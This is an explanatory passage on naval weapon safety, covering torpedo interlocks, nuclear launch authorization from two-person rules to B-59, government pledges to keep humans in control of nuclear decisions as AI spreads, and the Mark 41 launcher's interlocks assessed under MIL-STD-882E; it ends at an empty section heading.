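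In modern torpedoes, much of this protection is software. NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ships and their weapons, bases the safety design of one version of the Mark 48, the Navy's heavyweight torpedo, on a NATO standard for weapon software and the Department of Defense's system safety standard. The 2024 blog post *Navy's Advanced MK 48 Torpedo Faces Reliability Concerns Despite New Upgrades* summarizes a Pentagon test report on an upgrade that improved protection for the launching submarine. The testers also found that the torpedo's overall reliability had fallen below the Navy's requirement, but the post does not connect the two findings.

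### What a guidance wire adds

A submarine's crew can control a Mark 48 torpedo after launch through a thin wire. The Tides of History (2024), a history blog, explains that the wire unspools from a dispenser in the torpedo tube, and that a second dispenser on the torpedo's tail can add length. When wire unspools from both ends, neither the submarine nor the torpedo has to drag the whole length through the water. The crew can steer the torpedo using the submarine's sonar, which is better than the torpedo's, and can send new instructions if it misses. They can also turn it away or shut it down, for example if they realize the target is friendly.

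A guidance wire gives the crew some minutes of control that they would not have with most missiles, but only while it is intact. It can snag or snap, or the torpedo can reach the end of it. The crew may also have to cut it before they can reload, because it runs out through the tube's outer door and stops the door from closing. Without the wire, the torpedo continues on its last instructions and its own sonar, and the crew cannot call it back.

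A guidance wire might have saved Tang, whose bridge crew saw the torpedo turn and had perhaps 15 seconds to stop it, but no means of doing so. However, the wire would have had to survive a violent turn, and somebody would have had to be ready at the controls. A submerged crew would also have had to recognize the turn by sonar. An anti-circular-run device avoids these problems because it is inside the torpedo and works even if the crew can no longer control the torpedo. But it cannot recognize a friendly submarine in the torpedo's path, as a person might. It is sensible to use both, and to set the built-in limits on the assumption that the wire has already broken.

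### Two doors that must not open together

A torpedo tube is a hole in the submarine's hull with a door at each end. To load it, the crew shuts the outer (muzzle) door, drains the tube and opens the inner (breech) door. To fire, they shut the breech door, flood the tube and open the muzzle door. If both doors are open at once, seawater enters the submarine through the tube, which is 21 inches across for a Mark 48 torpedo.

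The British submarine HMS Thetis sank in 120 feet of water during trials off Liverpool in June 1939, after the crew opened the breech door of a torpedo tube while the muzzle door was open. Four men escaped and 99 died. The crew had first checked the tube using a small tap in the breech door, which should have let out a jet of water if the tube was flooded. Paint had blocked the hole inside, so nothing came out. Because a blocked tap looks the same as a dry tube, the check had the same weakness as an untested firing cutout on a gun.

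An interlock removes the need to interpret such a sign. A mechanical interlock connects the two doors with a shaft or bar, so that the breech door cannot unlock unless the muzzle door is shut, and the muzzle door cannot open unless the breech door is locked. Another interlock commonly prevents firing until the muzzle door is fully open, so that the torpedo does not hit it. After the Thetis disaster, the Royal Navy also fitted breech doors with a clip that lets them open only a crack at first. If water spurts through the gap, the crew can still force the door shut. The clip works even if the interlock, the indicators and the tap have all failed.

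### Ready to fire

Interlocks cover the tube, but the crew must also be sure of the submarine's position and the target's. On US submarines, the captain usually starts the last stage before firing by ordering "firing point procedures" and naming the target and tube. Three people then report aloud.

- "Ship ready" means that the submarine's course, speed and depth suit the launch.
- "Solution ready" means that the team has a good enough estimate of where the target is and how it is moving.
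- "Weapon ready" means that the torpedo has power and its settings, and that the tube is flooded and open.

The captain gives the order to shoot only after all three reports. Three people each check something different, and any of them can stop the shot by not saying "ready". Everyone in the room hears the exchange, so someone with no part in it may also notice a mistake, such as the wrong tube. Launching a nuclear missile requires the agreement of more people.

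A fault that nobody knows about will not appear in the reports. Tang's crew could have given all three honestly, because the submarine was on the right heading, the previous torpedo had run true with the same aim, and the crew had inspected the last torpedo within the past few hours. No inspection on board could prove that a torpedo would steer properly once it was running.

### Separate waters

A torpedo that works perfectly can still sink a friendly submarine. IFF radio queries do not work with a submerged submarine because radio waves at those frequencies barely penetrate seawater. Submarines also try to make as little noise as possible, so a crew listening on sonar may have only a faint sound to identify. Asking the other vessel to identify itself would give away the crew's own position.

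Navies therefore try to settle the question in advance by giving each submarine its own waters. Headquarters assigns it an area or a moving box along its route and tells other friendly forces where not to attack. Within its own area, a crew can assume that any other submarine is hostile. The American patrols of 1944 followed this pattern; Tullibee, for example, had an area north of Palau and a last date for leaving it. Under its orders, a submarine unable to transmit was to go to Midway rather than Majuro. When Tullibee failed to appear, headquarters alerted Midway to expect a submarine that could not radio ahead.

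Separate patrol areas protect submarines only if they navigate accurately. On 10 September 1939, a week into the war, the British submarines HMS Triton and HMS Oxley were patrolling neighbouring sectors off Norway when Oxley strayed out of position. Triton's crew saw a submarine on the surface at night, challenged it by signal lamp and, getting no answer they recognized, torpedoed it. Two of Oxley's crew survived. The rule meant to protect Oxley had then made the attack more likely, because Triton's captain had good reason to think no friendly submarine was there. Separate areas work best with wide gaps between them and a challenge before firing whenever the crew can risk one.

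### A torpedo from an uncrewed submarine

On 13 September 2026, the Royal Navy and the US Navy launched a Mark 48 torpedo from Excalibur, an uncrewed 12-metre British submarine, at a test range in Scotland. The British government's announcement, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, calls it a "live firing" and the first time either country has launched a torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel. According to *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026), the US Navy described the weapon as an exercise torpedo, so "live" refers to the launch and not to an explosive warhead.

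Excalibur has no torpedo tubes, and the Mark 48 is too long for its payload bay. Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026) reports, judging from video of the launch, that the torpedo hung in a cradle under the hull. This arrangement has no tube doors to open in the wrong order, but the vehicle still needs a way to prevent early release.

The British announcement does not say who authorized the launch, or how. The US Navy's statement concentrates on whether the torpedo and the vehicle worked together mechanically, electrically and in software. Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* mentions a special management system aboard Excalibur to "fire and control" the torpedo, and The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* (2026)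 says that the torpedo was fired remotely. If so, a person elsewhere probably gave the order. Neither publication describes the safeguards or suggests that Excalibur chose its own target.

In 2025 the Royal Navy's Excalibur was controlled from Australia while submerged in British waters (Royal Navy, 2025). But The Maritime Executive notes that it is unclear how the vehicle and its control centre exchange information about the vehicle's surroundings, which anyone asked to consent to a launch would need. The two navies have left command and control, along with tactical use, to a follow-on project called CUTLASS, which will use a different vehicle, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). It is normal to test the launch hardware first, but the 2026 test is therefore no evidence that remote human control of an armed submarine is dependable.

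With an uncrewed submarine such as Excalibur, the guidance wire would connect the torpedo only to the vehicle. An operator ashore would need a second link to the vehicle, which seawater makes slow and unreliable. Losing either link would end human control of the torpedo. If the torpedo then circled back, Excalibur would have no crew at risk, but a crewed ship or submarine nearby would depend for its safety on the torpedo's built-in limits and on the waters planners had set aside for the shot.

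## Ballistic missile submarines: a launch that needs several people

A submarine's crew can turn a wire-guided torpedo away for as long as the wire holds. But nobody can redirect or destroy a Trident missile after launch, according to *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), a retired rear admiral's account of British nuclear command. The US Navy therefore divides the checks before launch among several people, so that nobody can launch alone.

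### Dividing the power to launch

An American launch starts with an order from outside the submarine, and only the president can give it. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* lists as an advantage of this rule that the military does not make the decision. A captain who believes war has begun has no authority to fire on that belief.

Mel Lyman, a retired submarine captain who later managed weapon safety work, described the shipboard checks for the Naval Submarine League, partly to correct how the film *Crimson Tide* portrayed them. When a launch order arrives, officers compare a value in the message with a sealed copy kept on board. The sealed copy is under two-person control, so nobody may handle it alone. These checks guard against a false order from outside and against a single officer who misreads a message or lies about it.

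In the procedure Lyman describes, the captain then gives permission by announcing the release to the whole boat. The executive officer makes a similar announcement on a separate telephone circuit, and the missile crew must hear both before acting. Sagalyn (2015), in *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war*, reported from USS Pennsylvania that the weapons officer holds the trigger. The captain and the weapons officer would therefore need each other's help to carry out an unauthorized launch.

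The Navy also uses different wording for exercises and test launches than for real launches. According to Lyman, no drill includes the statement that nuclear weapons are released, so a crew that hears this statement has no reason to think it is practising.

Launching a land-based missile requires agreement from more than one location. *Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, describes two officers who turn their keys together, 12 feet apart, after which the crew of a second launch centre or an airborne command post must agree. The crew of a submerged submarine cannot ask another crew to confirm a launch, so the Navy relied on requiring several people aboard to take part.

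Nearly all these checks test whether the order is genuine, and none requires the crew to judge whether the president is right. Lyman mentions one looser test, which was that the message had to make sense in the context in which the submarine received it. This leaves the crew a little room for judgment, though after weeks underwater they may know very little about the context.

### Why the outside code came late

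A permissive action link is a coded lock on a weapon or launcher. The people on duty do not hold the code, so someone higher up must send it. American land-based missiles and bombers had coded controls while missile submarines still had none.

The lock was meant to prevent a small crew, such as two officers in a launch centre or a pilot and co-pilot, from starting a war on their own. The Navy argued successfully for years that a submarine launch was so complicated, and needed so many people, that a code would be redundant. Radio was another difficulty. A 1988 U.S. Naval Institute article described the links between the president and the missile submarines as few, fragile and one-way, and warned that a submarine cut off from them would have to sit out the war. Any added dependence on such links was harder to accept for a submarine than for a fixed silo.

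The radio argument is weaker than it looks, because an American crew already needed an order from outside and a code could travel in the same message. The new risks were that the code might be garbled or the lock might not open. A crew without an order had previously been forbidden to launch, and now it would also lack the code it needed to do so.

In 1992, after the Cold War ended, the Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction Commission, chaired by the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, reviewed all American nuclear weapons and recommended that a submarine launch require information from outside the boat. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994* (1994) announced a recommendation to put coded control devices on every US nuclear system, including submarines, by 1997. Lyman reports that the Navy installed the devices during the summer of 1997 and put them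 fully into effect on 1 October. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), citing secondary sources, dates completion to 1996 or 1997.

A safe holds the captain's key. The crew works out the combination from a value in the launch order, and War on the Rocks, a defence publication, reports that two senior officers retrieve the key.

Lyman gives two reasons for the change. With the Soviet threat reduced, the commission was willing to accept slightly less readiness in return for a lower risk of nuclear war. The code would also give the captain a second piece of evidence that an order was real. Separate organizations create the authentication value and the combination and distribute them by separate routes, and only the top of the command holds both. Lyman says the commission also considered the argument that a crew might go rogue and found it fallacious, though he is a submariner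 himself and may not be impartial. The safe restrains a rogue crew even if it wasn't installed for that purpose.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners want a weapon that always works when the proper authority orders it and never works otherwise. They call this the always/never problem. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, defines use control as measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use.

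A little arithmetic shows why the two halves conflict. Suppose a launch needs n people to consent. Each consents to a genuine order with probability p, and wrongly consents to a false one with probability q. If they act independently, then

P(launch | genuine order) = pⁿ

P(launch | false order) = qⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that each person consents to a genuine order with probability p = 0.99 and to a false one with probability q = 0.01. If four people must all consent, and each decides independently, a genuine order succeeds about 96 times in 100 and a false one succeeds once in 100 million. Each added person lowers the chance that a genuine order succeeds by about one percentage point and makes a false order a hundred times less likely to succeed.

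The trade-off is as favorable as it looks only if the officers' errors are independent. Everyone aboard receives the same message, hears the same noises through the hull and answers to the same captain. If a false belief convinces the first officer, it will probably convince the next three, and the chance of a wrongful launch is then much closer to q than to q⁴. This is the best argument for requiring the outside code and having different organizations produce the two halves of the evidence, which would add much more protection than a fifth officer in the same control room.

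Each required consent can also block a genuine launch. The radio may fail, an officer may make a copying error that prevents authentication, or the captain or weapons officer may be injured or refuse. The coded safe adds a lock that could jam, so the safe has two locks with the same combination, either of which opens it. If each lock fails one time in a thousand, independently, both fail one time in a million. The Navy also required that the new system neither delay a launch nor lengthen the message, so the crew derives the combination during other preparations. To guard against an unauthorized launch, the shore team that sets the combination works in two groups, each of which knows only half.

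The system also had to let the crew do routine maintenance and jettison a missile in an emergency. A control that blocked jettison along with unauthorized launches would have left the crew with a damaged missile aboard and no way to get rid of it. Interlocks on conventional missile launchers raise the same problem.

### The British letters

British submarines carry the same Trident missile, but launching it requires no code from outside the submarine. As Gower describes it, only the prime minister, or a deputy nominated in a crisis, can order a launch. Once the order is issued, two people handle it at every stage. Aboard the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate it, so that an overwrought captain cannot wrongly decide that a launch order is real.

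British missile submarines have no coded lock because of a policy called "last resort". Each new prime minister writes a letter to every missile submarine's captain, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government and its means of sending orders. A captain who needed a code from London could not follow the letter's instructions. The government did not always explain this. When asked in 1995 whether British Trident had coded devices, a minister told the House of Lords only that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent", according to Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament.

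Britain has therefore accepted weaker protection against a wrongful launch ("never") to protect its ability to launch when ordered ("always"). It partly compensates by allowing time to discover a mistake, since its missiles have had no targets set since 1994 and are at several days' notice to fire. Gower also says that advisers would tell a prime minister who had doubts to hold back an order until the last safe moment, because a cancellation might not reach the submarine.

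Requiring human consent can also prevent a launch that has been properly ordered. In a published reply to Gower, Robert Forsyth, who had served as second-in-command and then captain in Britain's earlier Polaris submarines, wrote that he and his fellow officer had privately agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. Forsyth argues that the law of war obliges a captain to judge an order as well as authenticate it. Gower answered that the pact was insubordination and had left a serious gap in the country's defences. Both have a point, because a person who can refuse a wrongful order can also refuse a lawful one, and no lock can allow only the first kind of refusal.

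Under the letters system, the captain faces another hard judgment: whether the country's government still exists. The captain must decide this alone at sea, after a long series of checks. A Soviet crew out of touch with Moscow had to make a similar guess in 1962.

### B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba. Each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On 27 October, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers had trapped one of them, B-59, underwater with its batteries nearly flat. They dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades as a signal to surface. The United States had sent the Soviet Union a notice explaining the signal, but the submarine captains later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

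The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes heat of 45 to 50 degrees Celsius, officers fainting from bad air, and explosions beside the hull. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach headquarters. He shouted that war might already have started and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Then he consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

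Arkhipov himself gave a quite different account in a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He said the dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced at night, when aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres overhead, blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired cannon close by. A captain, he said, might have dived on instinct and never learned that the shots were aimed to miss. He described no order to prepare a nuclear weapon and no quarrel. But he was replying angrily to a newspaper article that had revealed the affair, and he had reason to protect the Navy's reputation.

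Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a third version in 2012 (National Security Archive, 2022). In his account, Savitsky panicked on the surface and called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the way down. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. Ketov was not on board. Two men who were, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, also recalled an order, though neither saw what happened on the bridge. In a Peace News summary of their memories, drawn from a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, Savitsky gave the order twice, once submerged and once on the surface, and the crew began to prepare the tube.

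Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reported that Savitsky's fellow captains did not believe he would have given such an order. A later interview with Ketov suggests that at least one of them changed his mind. An order of some kind seems likely, since three crew members remembered one, but it is much less certain that Arkhipov vetoed a launch.

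It is also unclear whose consent Savitsky needed to fire the torpedo. Peace News writes that he needed both Arkhipov and Maslennikov to agree, but Orlov recalls a consultation and mentions no such rule. The National Security Archive refers to spoken instructions allowing captains to use the torpedo if an attack holed the hull. Burr and Blanton report that aboard B-130, a sister submarine, the officer guarding the weapon told his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. These accounts cannot all describe the same procedure, and the crews may never have had a clear one.

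If Ketov is right, Arkhipov's rank mattered less than where he was standing, because he could see the signal lamp that Savitsky could not. A second officer beside Savitsky in the control room would have formally met the independence rule but known no more than Savitsky did. B-59 is also a stronger argument for an outside code than the rogue crew that Lyman dismisses, because its officers were loyal and had good reason to think they were under attack. A code held in Moscow would have stopped them, but it would also have left the torpedo useless if the attack had been real.

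### What governments have promised

Since 2022, nuclear-armed governments have repeatedly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons as artificial intelligence enters military systems. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these promises. In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call that statement a valuable first step.

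The US Congress then put a version into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration restated the American commitment, promising a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing those decisions. Separate US rules cover conventional autonomous weapons.

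China's white paper of November 2025 says that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. But it has opposed writing phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they lack a clear legal definition.

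The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself, so a leader who responded to a software-issued warning by choosing from a software-written menu would arguably comply. The American promise also covers "informing" decisions, which includes the warning. Yet in March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces called artificial intelligence "integral" to the command's mission of interpreting large flows of data, as quoted in Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Whether that is compatible with the promise depends on what a human in the loop must check. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out that governments have not agreed on a definition or on a way to hold each other to account.

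The pressure to automate comes from the "always" half of the problem. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that countries are most likely to accept risky automation when they fear losing the ability to retaliate. It also expects some automation to help by delivering information faster and giving leaders more time. The Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership died, addressed the same fear as the British letters. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses calls for an American equivalent. A submarine that an enemy cannot find eases that fear without automation, provided its crew can still receive an order.

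In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems again with artificial intelligence in mind.

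## The Mark 41 launcher: interlocks and safety review

Unlike the crew of a ballistic missile submarine, who have time to authenticate an order and involve several people in the launch, the crew of a surface ship under air attack may have only a minute or two and may need to fire at several targets at once. The US Navy adopted the Mark 41 Vertical Launching System for these conditions. It is a block of upright cells built into the hull, each holding one missile. The first ship to carry it, the cruiser USS Bunker Hill, entered service in September 1986.

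In *VLS* (1987), Commander Leo Schneider explains how the designers tried to make the launcher safe. He was technical director of the launcher's programme office and had good reason to think well of it, but he wrote frankly about what the design took away from the crew.

### Missiles the crew never sees

In most earlier launchers, machinery took a missile from a ring in the magazine, moved it onto a rail on deck and turned the rail to aim. This was slow, but sailors could tell whether the ship might be about to fire by looking for a missile on the rail.

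A Mark 41 missile ignites in the cell where it is stored, two decks below the main deck, and flies out through a hatch. The launcher has no rail to load or point, so it responds faster and holds many more missiles (a cruiser carries about 120). But each missile connects to its firing circuits as soon as the crew loads it and stays connected for the whole voyage.

The crew also never sees the missile, because a weapons station ashore seals it in a canister. Only the canister's length hints at the type inside, and only roughly. Nobody aboard can take the missile apart or test it. According to Schneider, people who handle explosives had long relied on the principle that "seeing is believing" and distrusted paperwork. With the Mark 41, they had to trust a coded plug that the weapons station fits to each canister. The launcher's electronics read the plug to identify what is in the cell.

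The Mark 41 also did away with the daily test. On older ships, the crew could load a dummy round, known as a blue missile, and run the whole system. The Mark 41 has no blue missile because its designers did not want power reaching any cell unless somebody intended to launch. The weapons officer has to rely on the launcher's built-in self-tests instead, and Schneider admits that this is "not an easy request to make".

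Finally, the launcher works unmanned. Schneider warns that automation carries "the insidious penalty of taking the man out of the loop", and that crews had come to rely on that man to handle problems the designers had not foreseen.

### From standby to ignition

Several computers, called weapons control systems, handle air defence, anti-submarine and strike missiles. They send orders to the launcher, which routes each order to the right missiles. The designers' first rule was that no electrical signal should reach a missile until somebody intended to launch it. They also required at least three independent interlocks, some manual and some automatic, on every function that could set off an explosive or a motor.

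The launcher is in standby more than 90 per cent of the time, checking its own circuits and waiting for orders. In simulation mode it sends the weapons control systems realistic but false responses, which can include imaginary faults and missile stocks if the crew wants them, while the real launch circuits stay inactive. It can carry out a real launch only in the third mode, ready alert, and each weapons control system must order that mode separately before it can fire its own missiles.

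The launcher changes mode within milliseconds of a computer's order, so the modes are only as dependable as the software behind them. Simulation must also look real to be useful for training, which makes it easy to confuse with live operation, and crews with other launchers have fired missiles by mistake during drills. The designers therefore added barriers that do not depend on the mode.

The most important interlock is the launch-enable control, a key switch in the combat information center. The crew turns it only when the captain or the tactical action officer authorizes a launch. Until then, relays in every part of the launcher physically break the circuits that arm and ignite the missiles. Turning the key closes those relays, but no missile can fire until the launch sequence closes further relays downstream. Turning the key back before ignition stops every launch in progress. A second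 key switch at the launcher is a backup if the ship is damaged, and isolates the missiles during maintenance. A separate hard-wired switch blocks launches while people are working inside the launcher.

Each canister also has its own switch, which mechanically breaks all the lines to the missile's explosive parts. Someone has to walk into the launcher and enable it by hand before that missile can fire. The electronics constantly report whether each switch is set to safe or enabled, along with the launch-enable setting. These reports don't prevent a launch, but they make a switch in the wrong position easy to notice, unlike the blocked test tap on HMS Thetis.

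The software checks every message between the computers and the missiles. Each message carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, which the receiving computer recalculates to detect changes in transit. The receiver also confirms that the message is addressed to the right cell, arrives in the right order and names the right missile and warhead. If something does not match, it rejects the message and allows up to three retries before switching to a backup channel. If the backup also fails, the system makes the missile safe and shuts it down. These checks are good at catching garbled or misdirected orders, but they cannot detect that a correctly formatted order should not have been sent.

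The cleverest safeguard is probably the one for firing practice, when a ship may have to launch a single exercise missile from a launcher full of live ones. An operator tells the launcher which cell to fire, and the software compares that instruction with the switch positions on all the canisters. Unless the two agree exactly, the launcher rejects every launch order and will not enter ready alert. The wrong missile could be launched only if an error at the console matched an error in the launcher.

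The designers also planned for missiles that fail to launch. If a missile ignites but does not leave its cell, the exhaust ducts can survive the full burn of its motor while the launcher sprays the missile with water. If a missile fails to ignite, the crew leaves it in its cell until the ship reaches port. The launcher's crane could lift it out and jettison it, but Schneider considers that much more hazardous than leaving it in a cell that the launcher monitors continuously.

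The designers meant the crew to remove these barriers in stages as readiness rises, first by setting the canister switches and later by turning the key. After that, only automatic checks remain between a computer's order and a launch, and they test whether the launcher is working properly, not whether the target is hostile. This is unavoidable in a weapon that has to work, but it means that counting the safeguards in the design overstates the protection in the last minute before launch.

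### Three cardinal rules

Schneider ends with three rules that crews must follow in all circumstances:

- Only trained people may maintain and operate the launcher, and only by authorized procedures.
- No power may reach a missile until somebody intends to launch it.
- Nobody may mix simulators with live missiles.

Relays and switches largely enforce the rule about power, but the other two rules depend on people. A simulator is a device that behaves exactly like a missile when the crew plugs it in, so the launcher cannot distinguish the two. If somebody connects one while live missiles are aboard, software being run as a test has access to real weapons, which Schneider calls extremely unsafe. The launcher already reads a coded plug on each canister, so engineers could perhaps have given simulators their own code. But a simulator with its own code would not test quite the same system, and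 the Navy chose to rely on a strict prohibition.

To keep the procedures clear, the programme office decided to publish them only in the technical manuals, not in bulletins or supplementary notes that might contradict them. This seems wise, since several of the nine accidental firings that the Naval Safety Center examined involved people who skipped a published step or did not know it.

Before the launcher went to sea, more than 20 organizations carried out over 100 major safety analyses, and more than 20 panels reviewed the design. The number of analyses does not show whether they examined the right things. The Navy also flew over 50 test missiles and ran thousands of tests, including many that passed only if nothing launched. When Schneider wrote, the launcher had been in service for about seven months.

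### How much checking is enough

Programmes use the Department of Defense's 2012 system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, to decide how thoroughly they must examine each piece of software. The U.S. Air Force last amended it in September 2023, and a replacement has been in preparation for some time. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group chartered in 2021 had found 62 gaps in the standard and was still considering whether to revise it, replace parts of it or cancel it in favour of a civilian one.

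Engineers begin with the worst harm a hazard could cause. In the Department of Defense standard, a catastrophic mishap is one that could kill someone, cause permanent total disability, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical mishap could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal mishap could make someone miss a day or more of work, and a negligible one would not.

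For hardware, engineers combine a hazard's severity with its probability. For software, they replace probability with the software's degree of control, and a matrix converts severity and control into an index from 1 to 5.

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody and nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
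| Redundant: someone or something else must complete the command, with backup protection | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it informs decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the amount of work required, which the standard calls the level of rigour. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Index 2 does not require code analysis, and index 3 does not require design analysis either. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

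The index does not measure risk. Software with index 1 may be very safe, but someone has to do the analysis to find out. If the programme omits this analysis, the standard treats the omission itself as a risk, rated high for index 1, serious for index 2 and so on down. The programme manager must then record a decision either to pay for the missing analysis or to prepare a formal risk assessment for whoever has the authority to accept that level of risk.

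Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) divides software safety work into thirteen tasks. Engineers list all of the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed or ran at the wrong time. They write requirements to prevent the dangerous failures, then trace each requirement through the design to the code that implements it and the test that confirms it, since a requirement with no matching code gives no protection. The guide also warns that if a contract leaves out the safety tasks, the programme will probably fail to meet the requirements.

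### One launch function, with and without a switch

Software that sends the ignition command to a missile could cause an unintended launch. Such a launch could kill people, so its severity is catastrophic whatever the software's design.

If no person has a switch and the software goes from detection to ignition faster than anyone could intervene, the software counts as autonomous. Its software criticality index is then 1, so someone has to analyse the code.

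Adding a key switch that physically breaks the ignition circuit until an officer turns it is not enough to move the software down to the redundant grade. A person must then complete the command, but that grade also requires backup protection against each hazardous condition, and a single switch has no backup. A cautious engineer would call the software semi-autonomous, and for a catastrophic hazard the index is still 1. The code therefore still has to be read, even though the switch makes the ship safer.

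A second independent barrier, such as the Mark 41's canister switches, combined with good fault detection, makes the redundant grade defensible. The index then rises to 2, and code analysis is no longer required.

An appendix to the standard offers a second test, for use once engineers have actually found a defect. They count how many independent interlocks or human actions would still prevent the mishap if the defect occurred. Suppose the defect is a false ignition command:

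| Barriers outside the software | Index | Must someone analyse the code? | Risk from the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Yes | High |
| Key switch, off | 1 | Yes | Serious |
| Key switch and canister switch, both off | 2 | No | Medium |
| Three independent barriers, all in place | 2 | No | Low |

The Mark 41's designers had settled on a minimum of three interlocks about 25 years earlier. But if the faulty software is one of the three, only two remain and the risk is medium.

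The count includes only barriers that are working at the time. Once the crew has set the canister switch and turned the key, neither can stop a false command, and the same software defect goes from medium to high. The standard tells engineers to assess each hazard in every mode of the system, so they should do the count for ready alert as well as for standby. This matters most on a ship whose crew turns the key early and leaves it turned, as a crew might do before using the automatic modes of Aegis. The software then has far more control than it had with the key off, so a grade based on the key being off no longer applies.

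The independence of the barriers matters as much as their number. A switch that physically opens a circuit will stop a false command even if the program has failed completely. Another switch that looks identical on the console may only send the program a "do not fire" message, which works only if the program reads it correctly.

### The boards that review the work

Developers carry out most of these analyses themselves, so the Navy has an independent body, the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, to examine the results. McConkie, Bushor and Filo, in *Safety Process For Navy Gun and Ammunition Systems*, a briefing from the Navy's weapons laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, describe how the board worked in about 2008. One specialist panel examined software for the board, and another examined fuzes and the devices that start an explosion. The board reviewed a programme early in development,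 again before engineers settled the detailed design, and again before the weapon joined the fleet. It held further reviews before testing at sea or the start of full production.

The Navy also required the review for upgrades and for existing guns going onto a new type of ship. This is sensible, since a gun that is safe on one ship may have something different in its line of fire on another.

The board reviews the evidence, but other officials decide whether to accept the risk. Under the 2008 scheme, a programme manager could accept a low or medium risk, the executive above could accept a serious one, and only the service's top acquisition official could accept a high one. A programme manager under pressure to deliver therefore could not accept a serious or high risk alone.

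The board used a narrow definition of safety. McConkie and colleagues define a safety issue as danger from the ship's own equipment to the ship, its people, friendly assets or the environment. They exclude the weapon's effectiveness and the ship's ability to survive an attack. By that definition, the failure of USS Stark's crew to fire was not a safety issue, although 37 people died, and danger to the passengers of a foreign airliner does not clearly count as one either. The Department of Defense standard is broader because it counts any unintentional death as a mishap. DeLuca and Vega report that the 2023 change to the standard also carried out the first steps of a departmental plan to reduce harm to civilians.

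The technical guidance comes partly from NATO. The Dahlgren engineers analysed gun software against STANAG 4404, a NATO agreement on the safe design of computer systems that control munitions. A companion publication, AOP-52, gives guidance on designing and assessing such software. The software part of the American standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), draws on the December 2008 edition of AOP-52 and an American handbook of 2010. Allied navies that buy each other's weapons can therefore discuss software hazards in roughly the same terms, although two reviewers following the same guidance may still reach different answers.

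The US services also review some weapons together. In 2007 the Pentagon set up a joint process for reviewing special operations weapons, and members of the Army, Navy and Air Force boards attended each other's meetings. A standing group on weapon safety now works under a department-wide instruction on joint reviews, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

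### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

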